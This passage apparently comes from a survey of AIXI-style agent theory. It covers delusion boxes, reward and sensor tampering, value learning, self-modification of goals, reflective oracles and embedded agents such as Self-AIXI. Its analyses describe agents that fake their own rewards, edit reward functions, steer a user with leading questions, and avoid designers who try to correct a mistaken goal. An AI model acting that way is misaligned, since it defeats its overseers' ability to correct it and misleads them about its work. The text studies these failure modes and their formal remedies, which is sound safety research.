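$$q^*=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q),\qquad u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q^*)\,u_{q^*}(h,z)$$

Here $\rho(q)$ is the prior weight of program $q$.

One of Hibbard's examples amounts to guessing the state of a lamp. Every four steps, a coin toss decides whether the lamp will be on or off for the next four. At each step, the agent guesses whether the lamp will be on at the next step. The utility is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The agent sees the lamp through a sensor, but it can also make the sensor show whatever it likes, which serves as a delusion box.

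If the agent watches the lamp, it is certain of three guesses out of four and has an even chance with the other, for an average of

$$\frac{1+1+1+\tfrac12}{4}=0.875$$

If an agent whose goal is to guess the coin correctly controls the sensor all the time, it never finds out how the coin fell, and only half its guesses are right. A percept-based agent, whose goal is for its guess to match the sensor, can make the sensor agree with every guess.

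| A guess counts as right if it matches | Utility per step without the box | Utility per step with the box always on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor | 0.875 | 1 | Box |
| The lamp | 0.875 | 0.5 | No box |

Both versions have the same sensor, world and model of the world. Changing only what the goal refers to removes the delusion, so this example passes the removal test. Hibbard also replaces AIXI's mixture of environments with a single program, but the delusion occurs with or without that change.

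Using the box does not always hurt the agent, however. Once the agent has seen how the coin fell, it could fool its sensor for the next three steps without losing anything, provided it looks again after the next toss. Similarly, Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. His proposal removes the agent's reason to use the box, but the agent has a reason to avoid the box only when it needs information. In his other example, a hidden sequence has a 1 per cent chance of jumping at every step. After 50 steps without looking, the chance that it has not jumped is only about 61 per cent, so the agent still benefits from accurate observations.

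Hibbard presents these as two examples, not as a proof about a broad class of agents. An appendix to Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper on wireheading shows why a general proof needs a further condition. The agent's sensors are part of the world, so a utility function over states of the world can depend only on the number on the reward sensor. An agent with this utility function would use the box just as AIXI would. Everitt and Hutter therefore require a utility function that does not depend on the state of the sensors. If tampering can change the utility by at most $\varepsilon$, the incentive to tamper is correspondingly small.

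### How does the goal find its object?

Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model of the world. If they know the environment completely, as in chess, they can state the goal in terms of a model they supply. Hibbard concedes that they can't define a model-based goal if they know nothing about the environment. Designers know the physical world partly, so they can describe what they care about and let the agent look for a match in the model it learns.

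Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find Smith in its model from a description, which might include his name, address and photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. A wrong match may be worse than none. Suppose the model contains both Smith's body and a hospital database that records his health, and the description fits the database better. The agent then values something in the world and gains nothing from a delusion box, but it will edit the database.

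Even a utility function that correctly matches the agent's model of the world may stop matching it when the model changes. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that expresses 90 per cent confidence in one state over another as the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1). After further training, a new model might express the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that uses these numbers would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees this may want to keep its old model, or to update the utility function together with the model.

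An agent can also plan as though its present model will guide all its later actions, so it has no incentive to influence how the model changes. The utility function must still rest on a correct interpretation of the agent's beliefs, or the agent may find beliefs that score well because the interpretation is wrong. Everitt and colleagues expect the beliefs to be interpretable in principle, because an agent that leaves its model alone keeps a stable relation between its beliefs and the world.

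### Can an agent learn what to value?

Instead of writing the utility function by hand, designers could let the agent learn it. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that considers many utility functions and uses its history as evidence about which is right. It chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\text{history so far},a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

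where $h$ runs over complete possible histories and $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given everything in $h$. The designers supply the rule for calculating this probability.

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the design with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace. To add numbers, suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.6 to "home" being the right goal and 0.4 to "workplace", and that a correct delivery is worth 1. Flying home at once has an expected value of 0.6. If the delay from asking the owner first reduces the delivery's value by 0.1, asking has an expected value of 0.9, so the drone asks without being specifically programmed to.

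Now suppose that the flight to the workplace succeeds only half the time. An honest question is then worth

$$0.6\times1+0.4\times0.5-0.1=0.7$$

The drone could also ask a leading question to which the owner always answers "home". If its rule takes the answer at face value, asking is worth $1-0.1=0.9$, and the drone asks because the answer makes the easier goal look like the right one. If the rule accounts for the fact that the owner would have said "home" in any case, the answer changes nothing, and asking is worth only 0.5.

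In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when certain agents have this incentive to steer what they learn to value, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. The drone can fail this way even though both of its possible goals are about sandwiches, not percepts.

### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter applied the same idea to reward in 2016 with value reinforcement learning, in which the agent uses reward as evidence about a true utility function instead of maximising reward. The agent has two sets of beliefs. One, $B$, predicts the rewards it will actually receive, including rewards from a sensor it has tampered with. The other, $C$, gives the probability of each candidate utility function, and therefore of each reward an honest judge would send.

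Learning a utility function from rewards does not by itself prevent wireheading. When the agent observes a reward $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the utility functions that assign $r$ to $s$. Its expected utility after the observation is therefore always $r$, and Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further constraint the agent chooses exactly as a reward-maximiser does.

They add the constraint that the agent may take an action only if, in every state $s$ that could result and for every reward $r$,

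$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

The agent must expect each reward with the same probability as if an honest judge were giving the rewards. Similarly, looking into a fridge can tell someone whether there is milk inside, but deciding to look should not, on average, make milk seem more likely. Someone who holds a picture of milk in front of their eyes violates this principle.

In their chess example, the agent gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that assigns −1 to losing, and 1/3 to one that assigns +1 to losing. Both functions assign 0 to a neutral position. The agent can steer the game to either outcome and make its sensor always report a reward of 1.

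| Action | Value without the constraint | Value with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a neutral position | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, with an honest sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, with a sensor that reports 1 | 1 | Not allowed |

Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and fakes the reward, because losing and receiving a reward of 1 fits only the second utility function. The constraint forbids this action because it makes a reward of 1 certain, while an honest judge would send that reward with probability 1/3.

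For any permitted action, the value becomes

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in this formula, so the agent has nothing to gain by faking it. The designers don't have to list which actions count as tampering, or work out from the agent's model whether the agent has tampered. The constraint still permits some harmless tampering, such as making the sensor report 0 in a neutral position, where an honest judge would also send 0.

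In a small computer experiment, Everitt and Hutter combined five states of the world with four sensor settings, one of which always reported the highest reward. A reward-maximiser always chose that setting. For most parameters, every action the constrained agent was permitted to take left the sensor accurate.

The result covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it requires $B$ and $C$ to agree whenever the sensor is accurate. In the experiment, two states where the sensor was known to be accurate were enough to derive $C$ from $B$, because there were only ten candidate utility functions. A larger set might include a function that values the number on the sensor, and every reward, tampered with or not, would be consistent with that function. Cohen's camera argument depends on the same hypothesis, so the repair works only if the prior gives that function low enough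 weight.

### Where can an agent tamper?

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find such openings systematically. A diagram has squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. Arrows show what can affect what, or what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

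The analysis separates two targets, one of which is the input to the reward function. For example, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that the car has arrived, so it stops driving. The car's action affects the sensor, which changes the observation and therefore the reward. Hibbard's proposal bases the reward on the agent's belief about the world instead of on the observation.

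The other target is the reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that makes the function always return the maximum reward. Hibbard's proposal does not prevent this, because the agent could replace the function that scores its beliefs. Each target therefore needs its own fix, although designers can combine the fixes.

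For AIXI, altering the program that computes its rewards is another way to alter its percepts. The distinction between these two kinds of tampering starts to matter when the designers store the agent's goal where its actions can alter it.

### What happens to the anvil?

None of these repairs lets an agent predict what an anvil would do to it, so Agent C would still drop the anvil. Hibbard's framework leaves out the agent's hardware, though he suggests that the agent's model should include it.

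Valuing the world does change what death costs. Suppose that in the ten-step world a second machine takes over if the anvil destroys the first, and does work with a true value of 0.8 per step. An agent that values the work and correctly foresees its own destruction then compares

$$0.9+9\times0.8=8.1$$

for dropping the anvil with 8 for working throughout, and drops the anvil. Agent C reaches the same total by mistake, but here the total is right, and the designers gain by the agent's sacrifice. A reward-seeker would count nothing after its last percept. The change of goal can therefore make self-destruction sensible in some worlds, but it can't correct a false expectation of survival.

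### Would a repaired goal last?

An agent that can rewrite its own program might replace a hard goal with an easy one. Orseau and Ring studied such agents in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011). *Model-based Utility Functions* describes their model as an agent program running on hardware that can't be altered. At each step, the agent compares the programs it could run next and installs the one with the highest expected value.

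Hibbard proved that an agent of this kind never replaces its own program, and so keeps its utility function. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or write the program and that the agent changes it only for a strict improvement. If an onlooker could read the program, they might offer a reward-seeking agent more reward for installing a program that does nothing, and the agent's present goal would favour accepting. The second condition can hide a fault, since an agent that sees no difference between keeping and ruining its program would also leave it unchanged.

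In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues examined these ties. Each action in their model has an ordinary part, which affects the world, and a part that chooses the agent's next policy or utility function. They compare three ways of calculating

$$\text{value}=\mathbb{E}\left[u(h_1)+\gamma\,u(h_2)+\gamma^2u(h_3)+\dots\right]$$

where $h_k$ is the history after $k$ more steps and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A hedonistic value function scores each future step with the utility function the agent will have by then. The other two use the present utility function and differ only in their predictions: the ignorant one assumes that the present policy will stay in charge, and the realistic one allows for its replacement.

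For example, suppose an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ gets a utility of 0.8 for each step it works. While working at the first step, it can also replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Its successor then has no reason to work, so it stops, and the original function assigns a utility of 0 to not working.

| Value function | Keep the utility function | Replace it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
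| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each:

- Under a hedonistic value function, replacing the utility function with a constant 1 is always optimal, because it gives every future the highest possible score, $1/(1-\gamma)$.
- Under an ignorant one, two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent have the same value. The agent may therefore damage itself at any time without expecting a loss.
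- Under a realistic one, an agent that starts with an optimal policy changes only into policies that also act optimally by its original utility function, at least in the histories that actually occur.

The realistic result holds because the value of installing a successor that would act worse after some percept includes the resulting loss. Taking the same action in the world while keeping the present policy is worth more, so an optimal agent never installs such a successor. Unlike Hibbard's proof, this argument works however the agent breaks ties.

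All three results assume that neither the agent's percepts nor its utilities depend directly on its modifications. The model also assumes that the agent knows what each modification does, which may be hard to achieve. Fallenstein and Soares consider agents that approve a modification only after finding a certain kind of proof about it. If such an agent's reasoning system is too powerful, the system can become inconsistent and the agent can approve obviously bad changes. If the system is too weak, the agent rejects obviously good ones.

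Everitt and colleagues remark that dualistic agents are typically ignorant in this sense. In the table, ignorance produces only a tie, but any small gain breaks the tie, as the anvil's extra 0.1 does for Agent C. Ignorance isn't inevitable under the boundary assumption, and it can remain after that assumption is removed, because an agent could model its own modification correctly and still choose its actions with an ignorant value function.

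### Which goal judges the future?

Predicting the future correctly isn't enough to make an agent keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues note that their result for hedonistic agents also holds if the agent correctly predicts how its successor will act. In the example, the hedonistic agent knows its successor will stop working, but still values the replacement at 10 because it evaluates the future with the successor's utility function. A realistic agent makes the same prediction and values the replacement at 0.8. Both agents know their environment, can calculate every number exactly and discount the future equally. They differ only in which utility function they use to evaluate the future.

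AIXI's decision rule fixes its goal, maximising total reward, and lies outside the world, so no action can replace that goal. Once designers remove the boundary between agent and world so that actions can change the goal, they have to decide whether the agent should judge its actions by its present goal or a later one. This choice is separate from the four assumptions in AIXI's definition.

Preserving a goal also doesn't make it a good one. A realistic chess agent would refuse to replace its utility function but might still alter the program that reports the state of the board. A realistic agent whose goal is to maximise reward has a reason to protect that goal, along with the preference for a delusion box that it creates. A realistic agent may also resist designers who want to correct a mistaken goal. If it learns its values by changing its utility function, it may want to stop learning.

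In their later study of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this conflict in a grid world with rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can correct the function by visiting the user. It can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

| Agent | Which reward function it uses to judge the future | What it does |
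|---|---|---|
| Standard reward-seeker | Whichever one is running at the time | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Present-goal agent that foresees changes | The present one | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Present-goal agent that ignores changes | The present one | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Direct learner | The intended one, as far as it can infer it | Visits the user to learn more, then collects diamonds |
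| Counterfactual agent | The one that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function plans as if it did not know they could happen. Because it is indifferent to these changes, it may damage itself, but it also lets the user correct it. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice to build such an agent depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that people can change it.

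The last two agents can plan for a correction without resisting it, but each can still fail. A direct learner never observes the intended reward, so its designers must specify how the user's behaviour reveals it. If they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction. It may also interrogate the user by force to get information. The counterfactual agent can learn how the user updates the reward function, but it may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

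An agent that takes its values from people could change those people, so its designer again has to choose whose values to use. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard proposes a utility function that evaluates the world at one time by the values people hold at another. If the agent judges the future by the values people hold today, it gains nothing by making future people easier to please.

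The results for agents that use their present reward function assume that this function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Soares's trading partner, who reads the robot's memory before agreeing to a deal, violates this assumption. If the partner would trade only with a robot whose stored goal was to cooperate, even a robot that wanted to preserve its goal might have a reason to rewrite it. The privacy assumption therefore keeps part of the agent-world boundary, even in a model that lets the agent modify itself.

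## What still fails if the agent models itself as part of the world?

Work on AIXI uses "embedded" in two senses. In the first, the agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts, as things the world produces, much as a person might expect to oversleep on Monday. In the second, the environment can alter the policy that chooses the agent's actions, just as a stroke can alter a person's brain whether or not they have ever thought about it.

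An agent can have either kind of embedding without the other. In the self-modification model of Everitt and colleagues, an action can replace the agent's policy, but the agent is certain what its current policy would do. Joint AIXI predicts its own actions but plans as though nothing could interfere with them.

Most proposals for an embedded AIXI change what the agent can predict. Reflective AIXI can predict other agents like itself. Joint AIXI, Self-AIXI and the agents of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also predict their own actions, and Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI uses such predictions to anticipate tampering. Only Orseau and Ring's space-time embedding puts the agent's code entirely under the environment's control.

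The agent still has difficulty predicting itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a fully detailed model of a world containing the agent must include a model of the agent, which would need as much room as the agent itself.

### Joint AIXI and the echo

The most direct approach is to apply Solomonoff's method of prediction to the whole history, actions included. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its probability for the next percept is

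$$\xi_U(e_t\mid\text{history},a_t)=\sum_i w_i(\text{history},a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid\text{history},a_t)$$

where the weight $w_i$ of each hypothesis $\nu_i$ depends on how well it predicted the earlier percepts and also the agent's actions, up to and including $a_t$. In AIXI, only the percepts change the weights.

None of joint AIXI's hypotheses describes how the agent chooses its actions, so Wyeth and Hutter assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. They tested the agent's predictions in a simple world with two actions, 0 and 1, where each percept repeats the action before it.

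AIXI handles this world well because a short program can copy its input. The probability AIXI assigns to the whole run of echoes never falls below a fixed positive number, however long the run. For joint AIXI, some sequence of actions that no program can generate makes this probability approach zero. Along that sequence, the probability it assigns to the next echo keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1.

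Normalisation, which shares out missing probability among the possible percepts, removes the problem. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictions approach certainty in any deterministic world in AIXI's class that keeps sending percepts, whatever actions the adversary chooses. This covers the echo world, so the probability that joint AIXI fails to give the echo there can't have gone to the wrong percept and must belong to hypotheses under which no percept arrives. For example, at a bad step the agent might give the echo a probability of 0.7 and the opposite percept 0.001, with 0.299 missing. Normalisation raises the 0.7 to about 0.999. An agent that interpreted the missing probability as death would repeatedly expect to die in a harmless world.

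Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that uses the same hypotheses but weights them only by how well they predict percepts. It gives every history at least as much probability as AIXI's own mixture does, up to a constant factor, so including hypotheses that describe actions is not harmful in itself. The guarantee fails when the agent's actions also change the weights and some of the probability is missing.

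The positive result doesn't cover worlds that involve chance, and it doesn't include AIXI's guarantee of fast learning. The negative result depends on the adversary. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce a sequence that causes the failure, so Wyeth and Hutter left open whether it would behave well in ordinary worlds.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, allow an agent to be included in its own hypothesis class. Such an oracle answers whether a program $T$, given an input $x$, prints a 1 with probability greater than $p$, where $T$ may itself consult the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

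The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will print a 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program prints a 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were above 1/2, that probability would be below 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer no, which would make $q=0$. Similarly, a $q$ below 1/2 would force the oracle to always answer yes, which would make $q=1$. Both cases are contradictory, so $q$ must be 1/2.

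The oracle also fills in the probability that is missing when a program might run forever. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The oracle answers as though the program printed 1 with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5. An agent can find this probability to any precision by querying one threshold after another, halving the interval each time. The agent never has to run the program, so it can query the oracle about a program as complicated as itself without holding a working copy in memory.

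*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses reflective oracles to build a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about that class. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses can therefore include another reflective AIXI, which restores the grain of truth. The agent chooses at random between equally good actions, so ties no longer make its behaviour hard to compute.

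They also proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Their algorithm lists every possible question. At stage $k$ it tries answers to the first $k$ questions, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$, runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps, and discards any set of answers already shown to be inconsistent. It follows that a reflective oracle can't be used to find out which programs halt, because its random answers give too little information.

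*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies the construction to matching pennies. In this game, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player with a predictable pattern would lose to anyone who learned it. If both players know the rules, have beliefs of this kind and care almost only about the next reward, they end up playing approximately as if they were tossing fair coins, even though they aren't designed to randomise.

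Adding a single policy to a class can remove its grain of truth. Leike and colleagues consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every policy in the class cooperates until some date, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about these policies is also in the class. If "tit for tat", which repeats the other player's last move, is added, the best response can fall outside the class.

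Leike and colleagues note that an agent whose prior contains a grain of truth may still refuse to test an action it fears, as it does under a dogmatic prior. Agents that use Thompson sampling learn to play near-best responses in the long run, but they have to take risks that a cautious agent refuses.

The players must also share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate agents, but sensible for one agent's beliefs about itself and its world. Like AIXI, reflective AIXI receives its own actions as inputs. It can predict another reflective AIXI, but it doesn't predict itself.

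### The swimmer that doesn't trust itself

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has two sets of beliefs. One predicts percepts from actions, as AIXI's does. The other, the self-model $\zeta$, predicts the agent's own actions. At each step, the agent chooses the action that would be best if the self-model made every later choice:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(\text{history},a)$$

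Here $Q$ is the reward the agent expects after taking action $a$ and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent improves only its next decision, but it can learn through its self-model that it will keep making such improvements. Catt and colleagues gave conditions under which Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI. One was that the class of policies covered by the self-model must contain Self-AIXI's own policy, but they didn't construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using reflective oracles.

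The self-model must also be right about situations the agent has never entered. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, shows how this can fail. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose that staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, which is worth 1. If Self-AIXI assigns a probability of 0.6 to choosing to sink once it is in the water, it values jumping at only 0.4, so it stays and never discovers that it would have swum.

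The agent knows everything about the water and the islands, and is wrong only about its own future choice. AIXI can't make this mistake because it assumes that it will choose well, so the failure comes from self-prediction.

Looking two decisions ahead would solve this example, because the agent would choose swimming as part of its plan. But the problem would return with a longer sequence of decisions. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues prove in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that, for any fixed number of planned steps, there is a reference machine and a computable world for which the agent never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs. The proof uses dogmatic beliefs like those of Leike and Hutter, and it applies even when the agent has a grain of truth. The problem disappears if, as the agent ages, it plans further ahead and with smaller errors.

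Wyeth tried to show that enough self-trust, meaning the agent's near certainty that it will go on choosing in the same way, would also make its choices nearly optimal. He later marked the proof as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't normally take. He suspects that the theorem is false as stated.

### When the agent's own actions count as evidence

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two in hypotheses called "universes", each of which describes both the agent and its surroundings. An action can therefore change the agent's beliefs about its surroundings before any percept arrives.

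This matters when the world contains similar agents. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs of Soares's temperature game. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

An agent that follows causal decision theory asks what its action will bring about. Its choice can't affect its twin's, so it treats the probability $p$ that the twin cooperates as fixed. Cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $1+2p$, so it defects. Evidential decision theory instead recommends the action that would be the best news. If $c$ is the probability that both players make the same choice, cooperating is worth $2c$ and defecting is worth

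$$c+3(1-c)=3-2c$$

The agent therefore cooperates if $c$ is above 3/4. Against an exact copy, $c$ is 1, so both players cooperate and get 2 each instead of 1.

A simplicity prior encourages this reasoning. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, describing two copies in a universe takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

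Wyeth attaches less importance to the difference. He shows that, with reflective oracles, joint beliefs and Self-AIXI's separate beliefs assign the same probabilities up to a constant factor, so the choice between them is only an initial bias that experience can correct. An agent with a long life has time for this, but an agent playing a single round against a twin does not, and the bias can decide whether it cooperates.

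An agent can also go badly wrong by treating its own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize worth +1 and the other a frog worth −1. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize.

Now let the model choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, and concludes that the prize must be in box 1. If $\theta$ is the box with the prize and $a$ is the chosen box, the mistake is to use the first of these probabilities in place of the second:

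$$P(\theta=a\mid a)=1,\qquad P(\theta=a\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\tfrac12$$

The term $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the agent set the action itself, without the expert's knowledge, so the action is not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as evidence a self-delusion. If the agent were offered a guaranteed 0.3 instead of opening a box, it would refuse because it expects 1 from either box, even though it would get 0 on average.

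AIXI avoids this delusion because it treats its actions as inputs, as reinforcement learning usually does, and learns about the world only from what follows them. An embedded agent is vulnerable to it, though less so than the expert's imitator if it also considers other explanations of its actions. Suppose it gives equal weight to universes where something that knows the answer chooses its action and universes where its choice is a coin toss. Once it picks a box, it assigns a probability of 3/4 to finding the prize there, so opening the box seems worth 0.5 and it still turns down the 0.3. The first time it finds a frog, it rules out every universe where something that knows the answer chooses for it, and it then estimates the odds correctly.

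More generally, Meulemans and colleagues show that if their agent has a grain of truth, its predictions converge to the truth along its actual history. The self-delusion therefore fades with experience, but this doesn't help an agent that has only one decision to make or faces a decision it can't reverse.

In both the twin and the boxes examples, the agent's action is evidence about something it can't influence. That evidence is sound with the twin, because one program produces both choices, but it fails with the boxes, where the expert's knowledge linked the choice to the prize and that link breaks when someone else chooses. Ortega and colleagues note that an agent needs to know the causal structure to tell such cases apart. Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless prefer evidential reasoning because it lets similar agents cooperate and suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities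 but don't easily represent interventions.

### The robot in the radioactive room

Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI combines joint beliefs about actions and percepts with a reflective oracle. Like Self-AIXI, it looks one decision ahead, which Wyeth chose because it doesn't assume that the agent will control its later actions.

His example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. To add numbers, suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for cleaning the radioactive room if it behaves properly and 0 if it misbehaves, which happens 40 per cent of the time. Cleaning a safe room gives a reward of 0.8. AIXI assumes it will behave properly as planned, so it values the radioactive room at 1, however often it has misbehaved there. Self-reflective AIXI has learned how often it misbehaves there, so it values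 that room at 0.6 and goes to the safe one.

But self-reflective AIXI doesn't anticipate interference with the action it is choosing now. In the earlier example with the electrode, it would compare what happens when its arm actually pulls each lever, so it would keep choosing the left one and get 0.7 on average, while the recalculating agent learns to choose the right one and gets 0.8. Wyeth considers self-reflective AIXI's answer reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the best action for an agent that has control. He expects self-reflective AIXI to choose well when interference is equally likely to change its action to any of the others, or when it has no control at all.

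The same self-doubt keeps the robot out of the radioactive room and the swimmer out of the water. An agent that assumed it would carry out its plans would swim, but it would also go back into the radiation. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off like this is unavoidable.

### Who would foresee the anvil?

Whether an agent can foresee losing control of its actions depends on how it expects to choose the later ones:

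| Agent | What its hypotheses predict | Who makes the later choices in its plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | Percepts, including those that similar agents cause | The agent, optimally |
| Joint AIXI | Actions and percepts together | The agent, optimally |
| Embedded agent with unlimited planning | Actions and percepts together | The agent, optimally |
| Embedded agent that plans $k$ steps | Actions and percepts together | The agent for $k$ steps, then its self-model |
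| Self-AIXI | Actions and percepts separately | Its self-model |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Actions and percepts together | Its self-model |

The embedded agents in the table come from Meulemans and colleagues. With unlimited planning, such an agent learns to predict its own actions, but when it plans, it replaces these predictions with whatever policy it is evaluating. Even a confident prediction that it will soon stop acting therefore doesn't affect its choice. Like AIXI, it can be cautious about the anvil only if it expects its actions to stop having any effect.

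An agent that plans with its self-model has another way to foresee the danger. In the ten-step example, work pays 0.8 per step, and the anvil pays 0.9 once. Suppose the agent gives a probability $p$ to never working again after the anvil falls. Dropping the anvil is then worth

$$0.9+(1-p)\times 9\times 0.8=8.1-7.2p$$

and working throughout is worth 8. The agent leaves the anvil alone if $p$ is above 1/72, or about 1.4 per cent. If its self-model predicts that it will carry on working as usual, it makes Agent C's mistake and drops the anvil. Self-prediction therefore gives the agent a way to represent the danger, but it still has to learn that the danger is real, from milder damage or from what happens to other machines.

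The convergence results of Meulemans and colleagues apply to a true universe built from an agent program and an environment program that take turns exchanging actions and percepts. They don't cover an anvil that damages the agent program partway through, because the damaged machine would no longer be running the policy that the theorems describe.

In the most extreme version of Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. The world runs these bits and can overwrite them like any others. One can then score a design by what happens after someone writes its bits onto the tape, so a design that crushes itself loses everything it might have achieved later. This score fully accounts for the damage but doesn't explain how the agent would learn to foresee it. Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that a model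 with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021, departs further from AIXI. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and the computations running in it, without giving the agent a special position. The agent's goal depends on which computations the world runs, so it doesn't have to refer to percepts. But the theory requires that running additional computations never makes the world worse, which makes it hard to express a preference against running a particular computation, such as a simulation of someone suffering.

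### The reward is still a percept

Self-AIXI, self-reflective AIXI and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues all receive reward as part of the percept and value a future by adding up its rewards. Predicting themselves better doesn't change how they value futures. In the ten-step example, foresight only turns Agent A into Agent B, which still uses the delusion box. Like Ring and Orseau's mortal reward-seeker, an agent that foresees damage to its hardware also has a reason to protect that hardware so it can keep using the box.

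An agent's uncertainty about its own future actions could delay the delusion, but only by accident. Suppose a robot has to open a panel, at a small loss of reward, before it can flip a switch that fakes its reward. A robot that looks one decision ahead will leave the panel shut if its self-model predicts that it would probably close the panel again without touching the switch. But if someone else opens the panel, the robot will flip the switch, because that now takes only one decision.

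## What still fails in agents that can be run on a computer?

These embedded agents can't run on a computer in their exact form, because each needs a reflective oracle or an infinite mixture of programs. Simplified versions of AIXI can, and one of them has had the chance to tamper with its own percepts.

### How can AIXI fit on a computer?

Hutter's own computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, searches through candidate policies. Each candidate is a program of at most $l$ bits that has $t$ steps of computing time to output an action and an estimate of its expected reward. A bad program could be selected because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl accepts a candidate only after finding a proof that its estimate never exceeds the value AIXI's formula would give it. Each time it acts, AIXItl runs all the accepted candidates and follows the one with the highest estimate.

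AIXItl is computable but too slow to use. It takes about $t\cdot 2^l$ steps to choose one action. For $l=100$ there are about $10^{30}$ candidates, and a computer that ran a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to run them all.

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. The name stands for Monte Carlo AIXI with context-tree weighting, a method that predicts each bit of the history from the bits just before it. One predictor might use only the last bit, and another the last three. The method averages over all such predictors up to a maximum depth, as AIXI averages over environments. This class is far smaller than AIXI's because it excludes every rule that depends on bits further back than the maximum depth.

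To plan, the agent simulates possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. At each decision point in a simulation, it tries the action with the highest score

$$\hat V(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T_a}}$$

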